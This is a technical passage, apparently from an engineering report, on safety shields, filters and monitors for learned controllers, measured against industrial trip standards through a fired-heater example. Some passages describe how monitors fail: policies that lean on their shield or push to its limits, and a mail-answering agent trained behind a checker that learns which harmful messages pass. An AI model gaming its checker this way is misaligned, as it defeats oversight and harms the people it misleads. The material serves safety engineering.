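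A changing requirement is easier to defend when the rule stays fixed and only the facts change. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, built a shield for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. They compute a small shield in advance for each possible obstacle and combine the relevant ones during operation. As a precaution, the shield treats every area as unsafe until the robot's sensors have covered it, and the simulated robot had no collisions. But the requirement depends on the sensors, so if they miss an obstacle, the rule against hitting it never takes effect.

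Shields probably differ most from traditional interlocks in state estimation. A flow meter gives a trip nearly all the information it needs, while a shield for a car has to identify the objects on the road and work out where they are going. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes, a shield can keep the system out of a state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A shield on the Uber car in Tempe that used the car's own classifications would also have lost track of the woman's path.

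Adding a second copy of the same vision program would help little, because both copies would make the same mistakes. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, and it applies Simplex to perception as well as control. Volvo's factory braking had both its own radar and its own software. The industrial precedent therefore applies most directly where a simple instrument can measure the hazard itself.

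The fallback action also affects how much a safety system can safely share with the controller it overrides. Closing a fuel valve takes a moment, and a spring can do it without power. A backup controller that has to keep a pendulum upright or land a drone needs working sensors, a processor and actuators for as long as it is in control. If it shares any of these parts with the policy, the failure of a shared part may be what caused the takeover.

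A trip also stays in force until a person resets it, while a shield or Simplex monitor usually returns control to the policy automatically. Automatic return makes sense after a brief correction, but if the policy caused the danger, it may soon cause it again. Nesti and colleagues also warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. On the heater, the shield could return control to the policy automatically after cutting to minimum fire, but leave the restart after a full shutdown to the crew.

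Separate teams are useful even when the software is formally verified, because the proof assumes that the specification and the model are correct. If one group builds both the training simulator and the shield's model, a false belief like the one about the catalyst at Moerdijk would end up in both. The policy would learn to rely on it, and the shield would not detect the error.

The decision logic of a shield could be easier to test than that of a trip. Engineers can feed it thousands of dangerous proposals and simulated readings without disturbing the plant, and confirm that it rejects every proposal it should. They still need a proof test of the whole chain to learn whether the sensor detects a real loss of flow and whether the valve closes. If a shield has to intervene every few minutes, its ordinary work exercises much of this chain, just as frequent opening of a machine guard exercises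 its interlock. A shield for a well-trained policy may go months without a demand, and hidden failures then accumulate as they do in a trip.

### One computer and one flow sensor

Suppose a company replaces the heater's firing logic with a learned policy and runs a shield on the same computer. The policy and the shield read the same flow meter and control the fire through the same valve. The company could improve this design by giving the shield its own virtual machine, as Nesti and colleagues did, but still sharing the meter and valve. Or it could give the shield its own computer, flow meter and shut-off valve. The table shows whether each design would protect the tubes if the flow stopped.

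| Fault | Same computer | Separate virtual machine | Separate computer, meter and valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's program freezes the operating system | No | Yes | Yes |
| A faulty update overwrites the shield's settings | No | Yes, if the update cannot reach them | Yes |
| The processor fails and its outputs stay fixed | No | No | Yes |
| The policy's flow meter sticks at a normal reading | No | No | Yes |
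| The firing valve jams open | No | No | Yes |
| Liquid passes both meters but goes around the tubes | No | No | No |

The virtual machine deals with faults in the policy's software, which probably worry developers most, but not with faults in the meter or the valve. In the earlier calculation, a shared transmitter alone made burst tubes about 60 times as frequent, and better isolation between the programs would not change that figure.

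If the shield runs only when the policy proposes an action, it stops when the policy freezes, and the valve may stay at 60 percent while the tubes overheat. A trip monitors the flow whether or not anyone has sent a command. The shield should therefore run on its own clock and check the current valve position as well as each new proposal. A watchdog, a simple circuit that needs a regular signal from the shield, could also cut the fuel if the shield's own computer fails and the signal stops.

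The shield's designers must also make sure that the policy can reach the valve only through the shield. In the design by Nesti and colleagues, only the trusted machine drives the actuators, so the policy can only send it proposed commands. If the policy's program could write directly to the valve over the plant network, a software error or an intruder could bypass even a perfectly reliable shield.

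The last row of the table describes the Martinez accident. Complete separation doesn't help if both meters are upstream of the point where the liquid leaves the line. An independent measurement of the tube metal temperature might help, because it is closer to the hazard. The hazard analysis would have to identify the need for this measurement, since the shield and the trip use only the sensors in their specifications.

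### A shield that learns its model

Developers don't always have a model of the environment from which to compute a shield. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, let the shield learn one while the policy is training. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a value and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Their shield uses it to predict how the system will move:

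1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts the result of this action, and then the results of handing control to a backup controller for a fixed number of steps. It represents the uncertainty at each step as a region around the predicted state.
3. If all these regions lie within the safety limits, and the last lies within a smaller set of states where the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely, the shield passes the action.
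4. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. The check in the previous step has already established that it can probably bring the system back.

The argument resembles the one for the robot arm that always keeps a verified braking manoeuvre in reserve, but the guarantee here is probabilistic. Each step may add only a small risk, and the risk of a whole run is at most the sum of these risks. This avoids the build-up of risk that can occur when a shield allows a fresh risk at every step.

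Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and steering around obstacles. At the end of training, the shielded system stayed safe in all ten, averaged over five training runs per task. The theory guaranteed a minimum probability of safety between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the task. A standard unshielded method that includes safety in the training objective stayed completely safe in only one task, and its probability of safety was zero in four.

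The backup controller is a simple formula, and the developers prepare it and its safe set beforehand, so bad training data cannot corrupt either. The learned model is less independent, because the system learns it from a single data set of stored experience and then trains the policy inside it. A fault in the data can therefore cause errors in both the policy and the shield.

The consequences depend on the kind of fault. If the data contain too few examples of some situation, the estimated uncertainty grows and the shield becomes more conservative, as an interlock designer would want. But if a flow meter always reads 10 percent too high, more data only reduce the estimated uncertainty around the wrong values. The method assumes random measurement noise of a known size, so it does not protect against a constant error. A separate meter for the shield's check could reveal the error.

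The guarantee also holds only once the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. They were inaccurate early in training, and some safety violations occurred. These did no harm in simulation, but a real heater would need protection from the first day. The company would have to train the model under conventional control or keep the ordinary trip in service throughout.

The most complex task was a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling. The shield allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 at each step, or 10 percent over an episode of 1,000 steps. The robot never fell, but the shield gave control to the backup controller at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that the method depends on a good backup controller with a large enough safe set, which is hard to verify for such a system. A plant could similarly meet a safety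 target by leaving its heater at minimum fire.

According to the full version of the paper, the calculations can become demanding for systems with more than about 20 state variables, and obstacles with unknown movements remain an open problem. A model of the heater might have few enough variables if it covered only what matters for the tubes.

### Checking commands without seeing the plant

A checker that never receives the plant's state has a more basic limitation, which training cannot remove. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, studied this limitation in language models that judge commands to industrial controllers. The command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when the machine's light curtain is clear and dangerous when someone is interrupting the beam. A checker given only the words receives the same input in both cases, so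 any fixed answer must be wrong in one of them.

Taukoor and colleagues cite a project in which a language model changes the settings of a spray-coating machine, with no safety check between the model and the controller.

In one study, four language models judged 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Both cases in a pair had the same command, but the state of the machine made it safe in one and unsafe in the other. The models judged each case first from the command alone, then with the safety rules, and finally with the rules and the current state. A model earned credit for a pair only if it judged both cases correctly.

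| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The few successes without the state came from random variation between answers to identical inputs. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden this problem. Given only the command, Mistral Small rejected all 50 cases and was right in 33, while Mistral 7B accepted all 50 and was right in 17. Their scores differed only because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones.

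A checker can reject some commands without knowing the machine's state. If a rule limits the speed to 500 RPM, the checker can reject a request for 900. Giving Mistral 7B the rules raised the number of out-of-range commands it rejected from 8 to 32 out of 35. Two commercial-style content filters, which search text for harmful requests and received neither rules nor state, did much worse on commands involving interlock conditions. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but also flagged 26 of 49 commands that would be harmless in normal operation.

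The scores come from a small test that the team largely wrote itself, and all four models are small by current standards. Larger models might use the state better, but they would still have to receive it. A few lines of ordinary code that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right. That score was guaranteed because the same rules had defined the correct answers, but it suggests that a language model is an unnecessarily unreliable way to check a rule that engineers have already written down.

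A shield for the heater faces the same limit. Opening the firing valve to 60 percent is safe at normal flow but dangerous at low flow, so a shield that receives only the policy's proposed actions can enforce a maximum opening but not the low-flow rule. And if the shield gets the flow reading from the policy's program, an error in that program can make a dangerous action look safe.

Taukoor and colleagues recommend reading the state from a validated source and making sure the state can't change between the check and the action in a way that makes the decision wrong. Even then, they advise companies to keep the controller's independent interlocks.

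## What changes when the controller learns

A heater's firing logic behaves the same with or without a low-flow trip behind it, but a learned policy may behave differently if it trains behind a shield. The policy learns from the results of the shield's corrections, so it can come to depend on them or run the equipment close to the shield's limits. Either behavior would make the shield act more often, which changes how reliable the shield has to be.

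### From rare demands to constant ones

Suppose a shield has a rate of undetected dangerous failures, λ, of 0.000001 per hour, or 0.00876 a year, and technicians test it once a year. By the earlier formula for a single channel, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is half of 0.00876, or about 0.0044. If there are 0.1 demands a year, harm occurs about

0.1 × 0.0044 ≈ 0.0004 times a year.

At 100 demands a year, the same multiplication gives 0.44 accidents a year, which is 50 times the rate at which the shield fails. The result is wrong because it counts every demand that comes while the shield is out of action. As with the guard on the packaging machine, the first of those demands causes the harm and reveals the failure. If somebody then repairs the shield, accidents can't be more frequent than shield failures, which occur at a rate of 0.00876 a year.

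A more exact formula covers both cases. A failure at time t after a test causes harm only if a demand comes before the next test, at time T. If demands come at random at a rate D, the probability of this is 1 − e^(−D(T−t)). Averaging over t gives

frequency of harm ≈ λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

| Demands a year | Demand rate × PFD | Harm a year by the exact formula | Average years between accidents |
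|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.00042 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0032 | 310 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.0079 | 130 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.0087 | 115 |

The same shield allows about 20 times as much harm at 100 demands a year as at 0.1. Most of that increase occurs below 10 demands a year. Above that rate, annual tests hardly help, because a demand usually exposes a fault before the next test does. Designers have to make the shield fail less often, or have it detect its own faults and stop the equipment before the next demand.

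For this reason, IEC (2003) recommends judging a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour once demands come more than about once a year. By this measure, the shield in the example drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1, like the guard interlock. A shield that corrects the policy every few seconds is doing part of the control. IEC uses the term "safety instrumented control function" for an SIS function that must work continuously to prevent a hazard. It describes such systems as rare in the process industries and says engineers should treat each one as a special case, with further detailed analysis.

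The standard also requires the company to record its assumed demand rate and compare it with the rate in operation. With a learned policy, the company would need to repeat the comparison after every retraining, since retraining could change the rate.

### Operating close to the limit

Most shields that check proposed actions interrupt only when the policy is about to do something unsafe, according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If the heater's policy gets more reward for a hotter outlet, training will tend to push the tubes towards the temperature at which the shield cuts the fire. Operators of an ordinary control loop would normally set the target some way below it. The policy has no such margin unless its developers build one into the reward or the shield.

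A learned policy could earn the highest possible reward and still make frequent demands on its shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can train without any knowledge of its safety filter (another name for a shield) and eventually perform as well as if it had trained with the safety constraints in mind, provided the same filter stays in place afterwards. This is reassuring about performance, but it sets no limit on how often the filter has to act. The paper mentions earlier studies in which policies unaware of a filter repeatedly attempted unsafe actions.

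Thumm and colleagues cut interventions tenfold on their robot arm by adding a check that covers the whole action before it starts. The shield checks only one short step at a time, so an action can begin safely and still end in an emergency stop. If the action fails the added check, the program either tries random alternatives until one passes or picks a nearby position that the arm can reach without a collision. If it finds neither, the arm gets a neutral command, such as staying where it is, and the original shield remains as a backstop.

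Fewer emergency stops are better for the robot and the people near it, but they improve reliability much less. If each step lasts 200 milliseconds, as in the earlier work by Thumm and Althoff, the shield intervenes about every 80 seconds instead of every 8. Not every intervention prevents a collision, since the shield acts whenever one is possible. Still, both rates are probably far beyond the bottom row of the table, in the range where the demand rate makes little difference. The added check also relies on the same predictions and position measurements as the shield, so a tracking error would disable both.

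Demands on the shield will become rare again only if the policy itself stops proposing unsafe actions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies behind the filter they will later use, so that they learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides. The paper describes using the same filter in training and operation as critical. A company that replaced the filter after training therefore couldn't assume that overrides would stay rare.

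### What a policy fails to learn behind a shield

Suppose the heater's flow is low and the policy calls for the firing valve to be 60 percent open. The shield sends the minimum-fire position to the valve instead, and the policy receives the reward that follows from minimum fire. If the policy had called for 100 percent, the valve position and the reward would have been the same. So the policy cannot learn from the reward that 100 percent is worse than 60, or that both are worse than minimum fire. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem action aliasing.

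Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured what happens when the filter is gone. Their simulated robots had to cross an arena without hitting obstacles or each other, and a filter corrected unsafe actions during training. They trained policies with three robots and four obstacles, then tested them without the filter, both in the same setting and with 16 robots:

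| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from actions the filter let through or corrected | 8.0% | 100% |
| Standard method plus distillation | 0% | 13% |
| Learning from filtered actions plus distillation | 0% | 7% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2% |

With the standard method, all three robots still reached their goals, so a test that measured only task success would have missed the collisions. Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons for the collisions: aliasing makes the policy overvalue unsafe actions, and the filter keeps near-collisions out of the training data. To address aliasing, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to train the policy on the action the shield executed. In this experiment, that helped a great deal with three robots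 but had no effect with 16, because crowded situations were still missing from the data.

Distillation supplies the missing situations by generating states in which robots are about to collide, calculating what the filter would do there, and training the policy to imitate it. No robot has to enter such a state. With distillation and only local sensing, the policies had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes in the settings they had trained for. At 95 percent confidence, this result is still compatible with collisions in as many as one in 600 episodes. In tests with real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

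A mathematical guarantee also covers the policy when it runs without the filter. The filter lets a robot's safety margin h shrink no faster than αh, where α is a constant. If the unfiltered policy never exceeds this rate by more than ν, it can cut into the margin by at most ν/α, however long it runs. With invented values of 2 per second for α and 0.1 metres per second for ν, the limit is 5 centimetres. This form of the proof applies to robots that can change their velocity instantly. Turning the guarantee into a probability of collision also requires assuming that the training states cover those the robots will meet later. Layer of protection analysis has the same difficulty with scenarios that nobody has thought of.

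*CBF-RL* (2025) builds the filter's rule into the reward as well. Its humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests, CBF-RL did about as well as their own method with one robot, but with several robots that had momentum, it led to collisions in 23 to 67 percent of episodes. They adapted CBF-RL to teams themselves, so its inventors might have got better results.

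A carefully trained policy doesn't have to depend on its shield. But even a policy that imitates its shield perfectly is a single component, so if its sensor fails or its computer freezes, the system loses control and protection together. Distilling the shield into the policy reduces the demand rate, which is how often the shield has to intervene, but it doesn't add a layer of protection.

Gadipudi and colleagues remove the filter mainly because it has to know the state of every robot and do one calculation for the whole team. With 20 robots, the calculation took 16.9 milliseconds, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for each robot's own policy. The robots chose a new action every 50 milliseconds, so a team of this size could have kept the filter if its communications were good enough.

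### Disabling a shield after training

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, also suggest that a shield may eventually be unnecessary. They trained policies in six simulated grid worlds, for example to cross a maze of traps or to evade a faster robot, with only partial information about their surroundings. In some runs they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes. In others they phased it out, applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six worlds:

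| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues describe the policy as "overly reliant" on the shield after a sudden removal. Phasing the shield out works much better because the policy gradually experiences the consequences of its own unsafe choices. This requires it to make some unsafe choices, which is why there were 27 violations during the phase-out.

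People can have sensible reasons for wanting to disable a shield. It may be so conservative that it reduces performance, particularly if it forbids some states that are undesirable but not dangerous. A policy without a shield may also be easier to verify formally, because the analysis doesn't have to model the shield.

Process companies sometimes take a safety function out of service. IEC advises considering a formal assessment first, to make sure the remaining functions are still appropriate. A good record from the BPCS would be a poor reason to remove a trip, because the company built up that record while the trip was active. The trip is also there partly for stuck sensors and jammed valves, which training cannot prevent. In the simulations, by contrast, the policy faced the same six worlds after training as before, and a violation resulted only in a bad score.

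The right specification removes part of the disagreement. If a forbidden state is undesirable but not hazardous, the company can take it out of the safety specification and keep the shield for everything else. If the shield is too cautious about a real hazard, engineers can improve its model or review its limit, as they would review a longer delay for the heater's trip. Developers could also phase out the shield in simulation, then restore it before the policy runs real equipment. The policy would then place few demands on the shield, which would still protect against faults that training never included.

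### Shields that learn

A shield can also learn which actions to block. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a policy that starts with no information about which actions are catastrophic. Whenever the policy takes one, the program stores the action and the state in a table, and the shield blocks that combination from then on. Several policies can share the table, so after one car in a fleet makes a mistake, the shield blocks that action in that state for every car.

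The method rests on three assumptions, which the paper calls limiting. The environment must consist of separate states, the list of catastrophes must be short enough to store, and something must tell the program which action caused each catastrophe. Identifying that action is often hard because it may have come several steps earlier. The paper suggests rerunning the events backwards in a simulator or having experts investigate, as they do after aviation accidents.

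This shield is more independent of the policy than one might expect. The policy cannot erase or overrule the table, the table stays the same when the policy switches tasks, and the judgement about what counts as a catastrophe comes from outside the policy. But the table contains only mistakes that some policy has already made, so the shield blocks nothing in any new states that a retrained policy may reach.

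On the heater, this would require far too many accidents. Suppose the program divides the flow into 100 levels and the valve position into 100 steps. If 20 flow levels are too low and 95 valve steps are above minimum fire, there are 1,900 dangerous combinations, and each would have to burst a tube once. The low-flow trip covers all of them with one rule. A shield that generalises from past accidents would need fewer examples, but, according to the paper, it could also let a known mistake through again. Companies have the same trouble learning from accidents, as Marathon did at Martinez.

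Newer methods learn from ordinary operating data, so they do not need examples of every kind of catastrophe, but this ties the shield more closely to the policy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield continuously with new data, and the policy sometimes has to explore beyond the actions the shield allows. What the shield permits therefore depends partly on which states the policy has visited. *FAITH* (2026) separates the two more. Its filter has its own network and training objective, and it learns from stored experience that includes early unsafe actions. This older data is useful because a policy that has become good at avoiding danger produces few new examples of it. However, a faulty sensor could still give both the policy and the filter bad data.

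Even good data leave some uncertainty about the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that statistical errors in a single best estimate of the environment compromise the shield's guarantee. Its shield must be safe for every model in a range that fits the data, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. If this confidence is 99 percent, the true environment has up to a 1 percent chance of lying outside the range. A risk calculation would count that 1 percent alongside the PFD. It is more than twice the 0.0044 from the hardware example, and more frequent proof tests would not reduce it.

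### When stopping is not safe

Thumm and colleagues' shield works only if the robot can always reach a state in which it stays safe indefinitely, such as a complete stop. One of their simulated tasks broke this assumption. The robot had to touch the correct button among several, and touching a wrong one counted as a violation. As soon as it touched the correct button, that button became a wrong one, so a robot that had stopped there was in violation without moving. Thumm and colleagues left the buttons out of the shield and used it only to prevent collisions.

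Momentum causes a related problem. In work by Gadipudi and colleagues, a robot may be coasting towards an obstacle so fast that no available acceleration satisfies the filter's rules. The filter then relaxes the rules as little as it can, which keeps the calculation from failing but does not guarantee safety. A shield for such a system has to act while a safe action still exists, so it must predict well how the system will move.

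A drone's backup controller might have to work for half an hour before the drone reaches a landing place. At a failure rate of 0.000001 per hour, the chance that the backup's hardware fails in that time is 0.0000005, which is negligible next to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0044. It is harder to ensure that the backup can handle the conditions in which it takes over, which might include strong wind or a damaged motor.

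States that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. IEC requires the safety specification to identify such cases and gives the example of several units releasing material to the same flare at once. Similarly, one self-driving car stopped at the roadside may be safe, but a hundred stopped by a shared software fault could block ambulances. A shield that checks only its own car would not detect this.

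### Harms that no sensor measures

IEC also requires the specification to list the process measurements and the values at which the system trips. This is easy for the heater, because low flow can be defined by a number. Some harms are harder to define with a number. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) studies a robot that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The paper's filter uses a learned internal description of the scene instead of a simple measurement, and it let a well-trained policy work without unnecessary overrides.

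The paper's test of a weaker policy shows one way to keep a learned filter independent. That policy had learned from 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. The researchers had secretly sealed the opening so that nothing could fall out, so the demonstrations never showed the consequences of a bad grip. The filter did not inherit this gap because the researchers had already used it with a human operator. But with spilt sweets, anyone can at least see whether a failure has occurred.

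A language-model agent, a program that uses a text-generating model to carry out tasks, can do harm that is much harder to recognise. If it answers a company's mail, one of its messages might mislead a customer without containing a single false sentence. Another might be harmless to most readers and reveal a secret to one of them. No instrument measures this, so the usual substitute is a second model that judges the text. Suppose this checker misses 5 percent of harmful messages, for a risk reduction factor of 20. If the agent and the checker share a blind spot that covers 10 percent of the harmful messages, the checker misses

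0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

of them, and the factor falls to about 7. These figures are invented, but two models trained on similar text could easily share a blind spot.

Training an agent behind the checker could make the checker less effective. An agent that earns reward only for messages that pass will learn which messages pass. If, as a result, half of its remaining harmful messages were of a type the checker misses, the risk reduction factor would be at most 2, even though the checker had not changed. Layer of protection analysis does not account for this effect because it uses constant PFDs. A low-flow trip is less vulnerable, but a policy might still learn to favour conditions in which the flow meter reads too high.

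Companies can still put simple limits on such an agent, such as how much money it may spend, which files it may change and how many messages it may send in an hour. Ordinary code can enforce these limits without evaluating any text, much as a robot's speed limit applies regardless of the robot's task. The limits restrict how much damage a bad decision can do, but a single misleading message would still get through.

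## Learned controllers under current standards and in operating plants

Few rules cover a learned policy that runs a company's fired heater. IEC 61511 leaves the basic process control system (BPCS) to the company as long as the safety instrumented system (SIS) stays separate, whether an engineer wrote the firing logic or a computer learned it. The rules become much stricter once a learned program takes over part of the protection.

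### Three uses of AI

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC set out the possibilities in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually known by its number, TR 5469. It gives guidance rather than requirements, and covers three uses of AI:

- **Inside a safety function.** For example, a neural network could decide when the heater's fuel valve has to close.
- **In equipment that a non-AI safety function protects.** A learned policy could run the burners, with the ordinary low-flow trip behind it.
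- **As a design tool.** Engineers could use an AI program to write or check the logic of the trip.

The policies in the earlier heater examples belong to the second use. TR 5469 concentrates on the other two, but one section covers supervising an AI system with constraints that keep it within safe limits, which is what a shield does. Another covers detecting when to switch away from the AI system, as a Simplex monitor does.

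When ISO/IEC published the report, the established functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) identifies a table of software techniques in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as the main passage on the subject. The table mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults and recommends against it from safety integrity level (SIL) 2 upwards. These restrictions do not prevent a company from using a learned policy in the basic process control system (BPCS).

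One reason for the caution is that developers of a learned function rely less on a written specification and more on data. An engineer can check the logic of a low-flow trip against a sentence such as "close the valve below this flow". If a network has learned to recognise danger from examples, the examples replace that sentence, and a reviewer has much less to check the network against.

ISO/IEC also warns that models can neglect extreme conditions. The few critical examples in the data carry less weight as developers add ordinary ones. If a safety function continues to learn after testing, its behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested, and the test results are no longer evidence about the running program.

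### Which side of the separation?

TR 5469 sorts each application by how the AI could affect a safety function. The definitions in the table come from ISO/IEC, and the heater examples are one possible interpretation of them.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the heater |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A learned shield that closes the fuel valve |
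| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions automatically | A network that looks for signs of a failing flow sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A program that writes the trip's logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A program that helps to design a display for operators |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A policy that changes how often the trip has to act |
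| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network that plans tube cleaning from a copy of the plant's data |

ISO/IEC's example for level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system, which describes a learned firing policy well. If a new policy raises the number of demands on the low-flow trip from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, and the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.005, the expected frequency of burst tubes rises from 0.0005 to 0.0025 a year. This happens without any change to the trip, and even if the trip shares nothing with the policy.

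To qualify for level D, an application needs both sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour. ISO/IEC gives a hypervisor as an example of segregation, and Nesti and colleagues used one to isolate their neural networks. A hypervisor can stop the policy from overwriting the shield's memory, but not from repeatedly driving the heater towards a trip. The company would therefore also have to limit the policy's commands so that it could not make demands on the shield more frequent, which is difficult to demonstrate for a policy that controls the fire.

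Level C also includes AI that clearly reduces risk but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. A network that warns operators of an approaching loss of flow could qualify if the company claimed no credit for it in the risk calculation. Its warnings might prevent some demands, but the heater would still meet its target without them.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to a safety system for industrial sites. Its AI predicts how hydrogen would spread through an enclosed space and gives operators the prediction. An independent emergency shutdown system with a conventional logic solver performs the safety function. The paper assigns the AI to level D and states that this level allows developers to update the model while it is in service.

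The separation is sound in the sense that the shutdown system will still work if the prediction is wrong. But the prediction is meant to influence operators. If it wrongly indicates that an area is clear, they might enter it or delay isolating the leak. A company that claimed credit for the operators' response would have to count the prediction as part of that response, along with the sensor, the display and the people. Level C, or even one of the A levels, might then fit better than D, and updating the model without a new review would be harder to justify.

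### The three technology classes

The second half of the scheme classifies the AI technology itself. As the hydrogen dispersion paper summarises it, engineers can develop and review a class I system with existing functional safety techniques. They can do this only partly for class II, and not at all for class III. TR 5469 then qualitatively ranks the risk of different combinations of class and usage level.

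In defining the classes, ISO/IEC emphasises how well people understand the relationship that a model represents, so the classes don't correspond simply to named techniques such as "neural network" or "regression". If a known scientific relationship connects the inputs to the output, the model can be transparent and reasonably complete, and engineers can show that it meets the safety requirements. If the phenomenon is too complex for a scientific model, the learned model may be neither transparent nor complete.

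For example, a small formula that estimates tube temperature from flow and firing rate might qualify for class I, because engineers could check it against the physics of heat transfer. A large network that classifies flames as safe or dangerous from a camera image would probably belong to class II or III. Even if both programs performed equally well in ordinary tests, engineers could predict much more confidently how the formula would behave in untested conditions.

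When a technology cannot be shown to comply directly with existing standards, TR 5469 divides the work into creating the model, validating it and executing it. At each stage, developers choose the properties that matter and derive acceptance criteria from them. IEC 61511 similarly follows a safety function from specification to operation, but under TR 5469 the safety case also covers the training data.

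### Giving a network part of the failure budget

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* argues that any learned part of a safety function will have its own probability of failure, so engineers have to reserve part of the permitted failure rate for it. It also argues that they have to weight each of a classifier's errors by its importance rather than simply count them, and that this weighting can be difficult with large, complex data sets.

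Suppose a network replaces the logic that decides whether the heater's flow is dangerously low. If the whole trip is allowed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005, and the sensor and valve account for 0.004, that leaves 0.001 for the network. To show with 95 percent confidence that the network misses no more than one demand in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 independent test demands without a miss. If the network missed one, the company would need about 4,700 in total.

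The heater has a real demand only once in ten years, so nearly all of these tests would have to be run in simulation or under deliberately created conditions. They would also have to resemble real demands, because three thousand variations of a pump failure provide little evidence about liquid that passes the meter and then leaves the line, as it did at Martinez.

The paper distinguishes between wrong decisions on inputs from the domain the network was designed for and correct decisions on inputs from outside it. The second kind is easy to overlook because a test would count it as a success, even though the developers had no good reason to expect the network to succeed again on a similar input.

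A conventional comparison of the flow with a fixed limit can also be wrong, mainly because of an error in the limit or the meter. Replacing the comparison with a network adds a third possible source of error, with no obvious benefit on this heater. The case for a learned safety function is stronger where no simple instrument can detect the hazard, for example when a machine has to recognise a person.

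### The third edition of IEC 61508

The process and machinery standards derive from IEC 61508, so its treatment of AI is likely to influence theirs. IEC's catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the third edition as in development and gives 13 November 2026 as the date voting on its final draft closed.

In an earlier draft, the scope of part 1 covered class I software, and class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope did not mention class III, according to the British Standards Institution's consultation page, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. IEC circulated part 4 of the draft, which contains the definitions, for a vote from February to May 2025.

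The draft of part 3, on software, was less clear. Its scope, as BSI reproduced it, listed classes II and III after class I without the condition about TS 22440. Read literally, it could have covered class III software, which part 1 left out. This may have been only a drafting error, but a company with a learned shield would want to know which version was kept.

IEC's summary of the final draft lists a "clarification" of the scope on AI among the changes but does not repeat the rule for class II, so it would be premature to cite the 2025 wording as a requirement of the third edition. According to IEC's summary of part 4, the definitions of all three software technology classes remain.

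The condition also depends on an unfinished document, TS 22440-1, which contains the requirements. DIN, the German standards institute, lists it in *Artificial intelligence* as a project that began in February 2025. Part 3 of the series gives examples of application. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* lists it as a project whose committee vote closed on 10 April 2026.

| Document | What it provides | Latest recorded stage |
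|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on AI and functional safety | Published in January 2024 |
| IEC 61508, third edition | General functional safety requirements | Final vote closed on 13 November 2026, not yet published |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | Requirements for AI and functional safety | Project begun in February 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 | Examples of application | Committee vote closed on 10 April 2026 |

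A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the TS 22440 series, which covers the same three uses as TR 5469. BSI describes the series as applicable to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. Unlike TR 5469, part 1 will contain requirements, so an assessor will have something definite to check.

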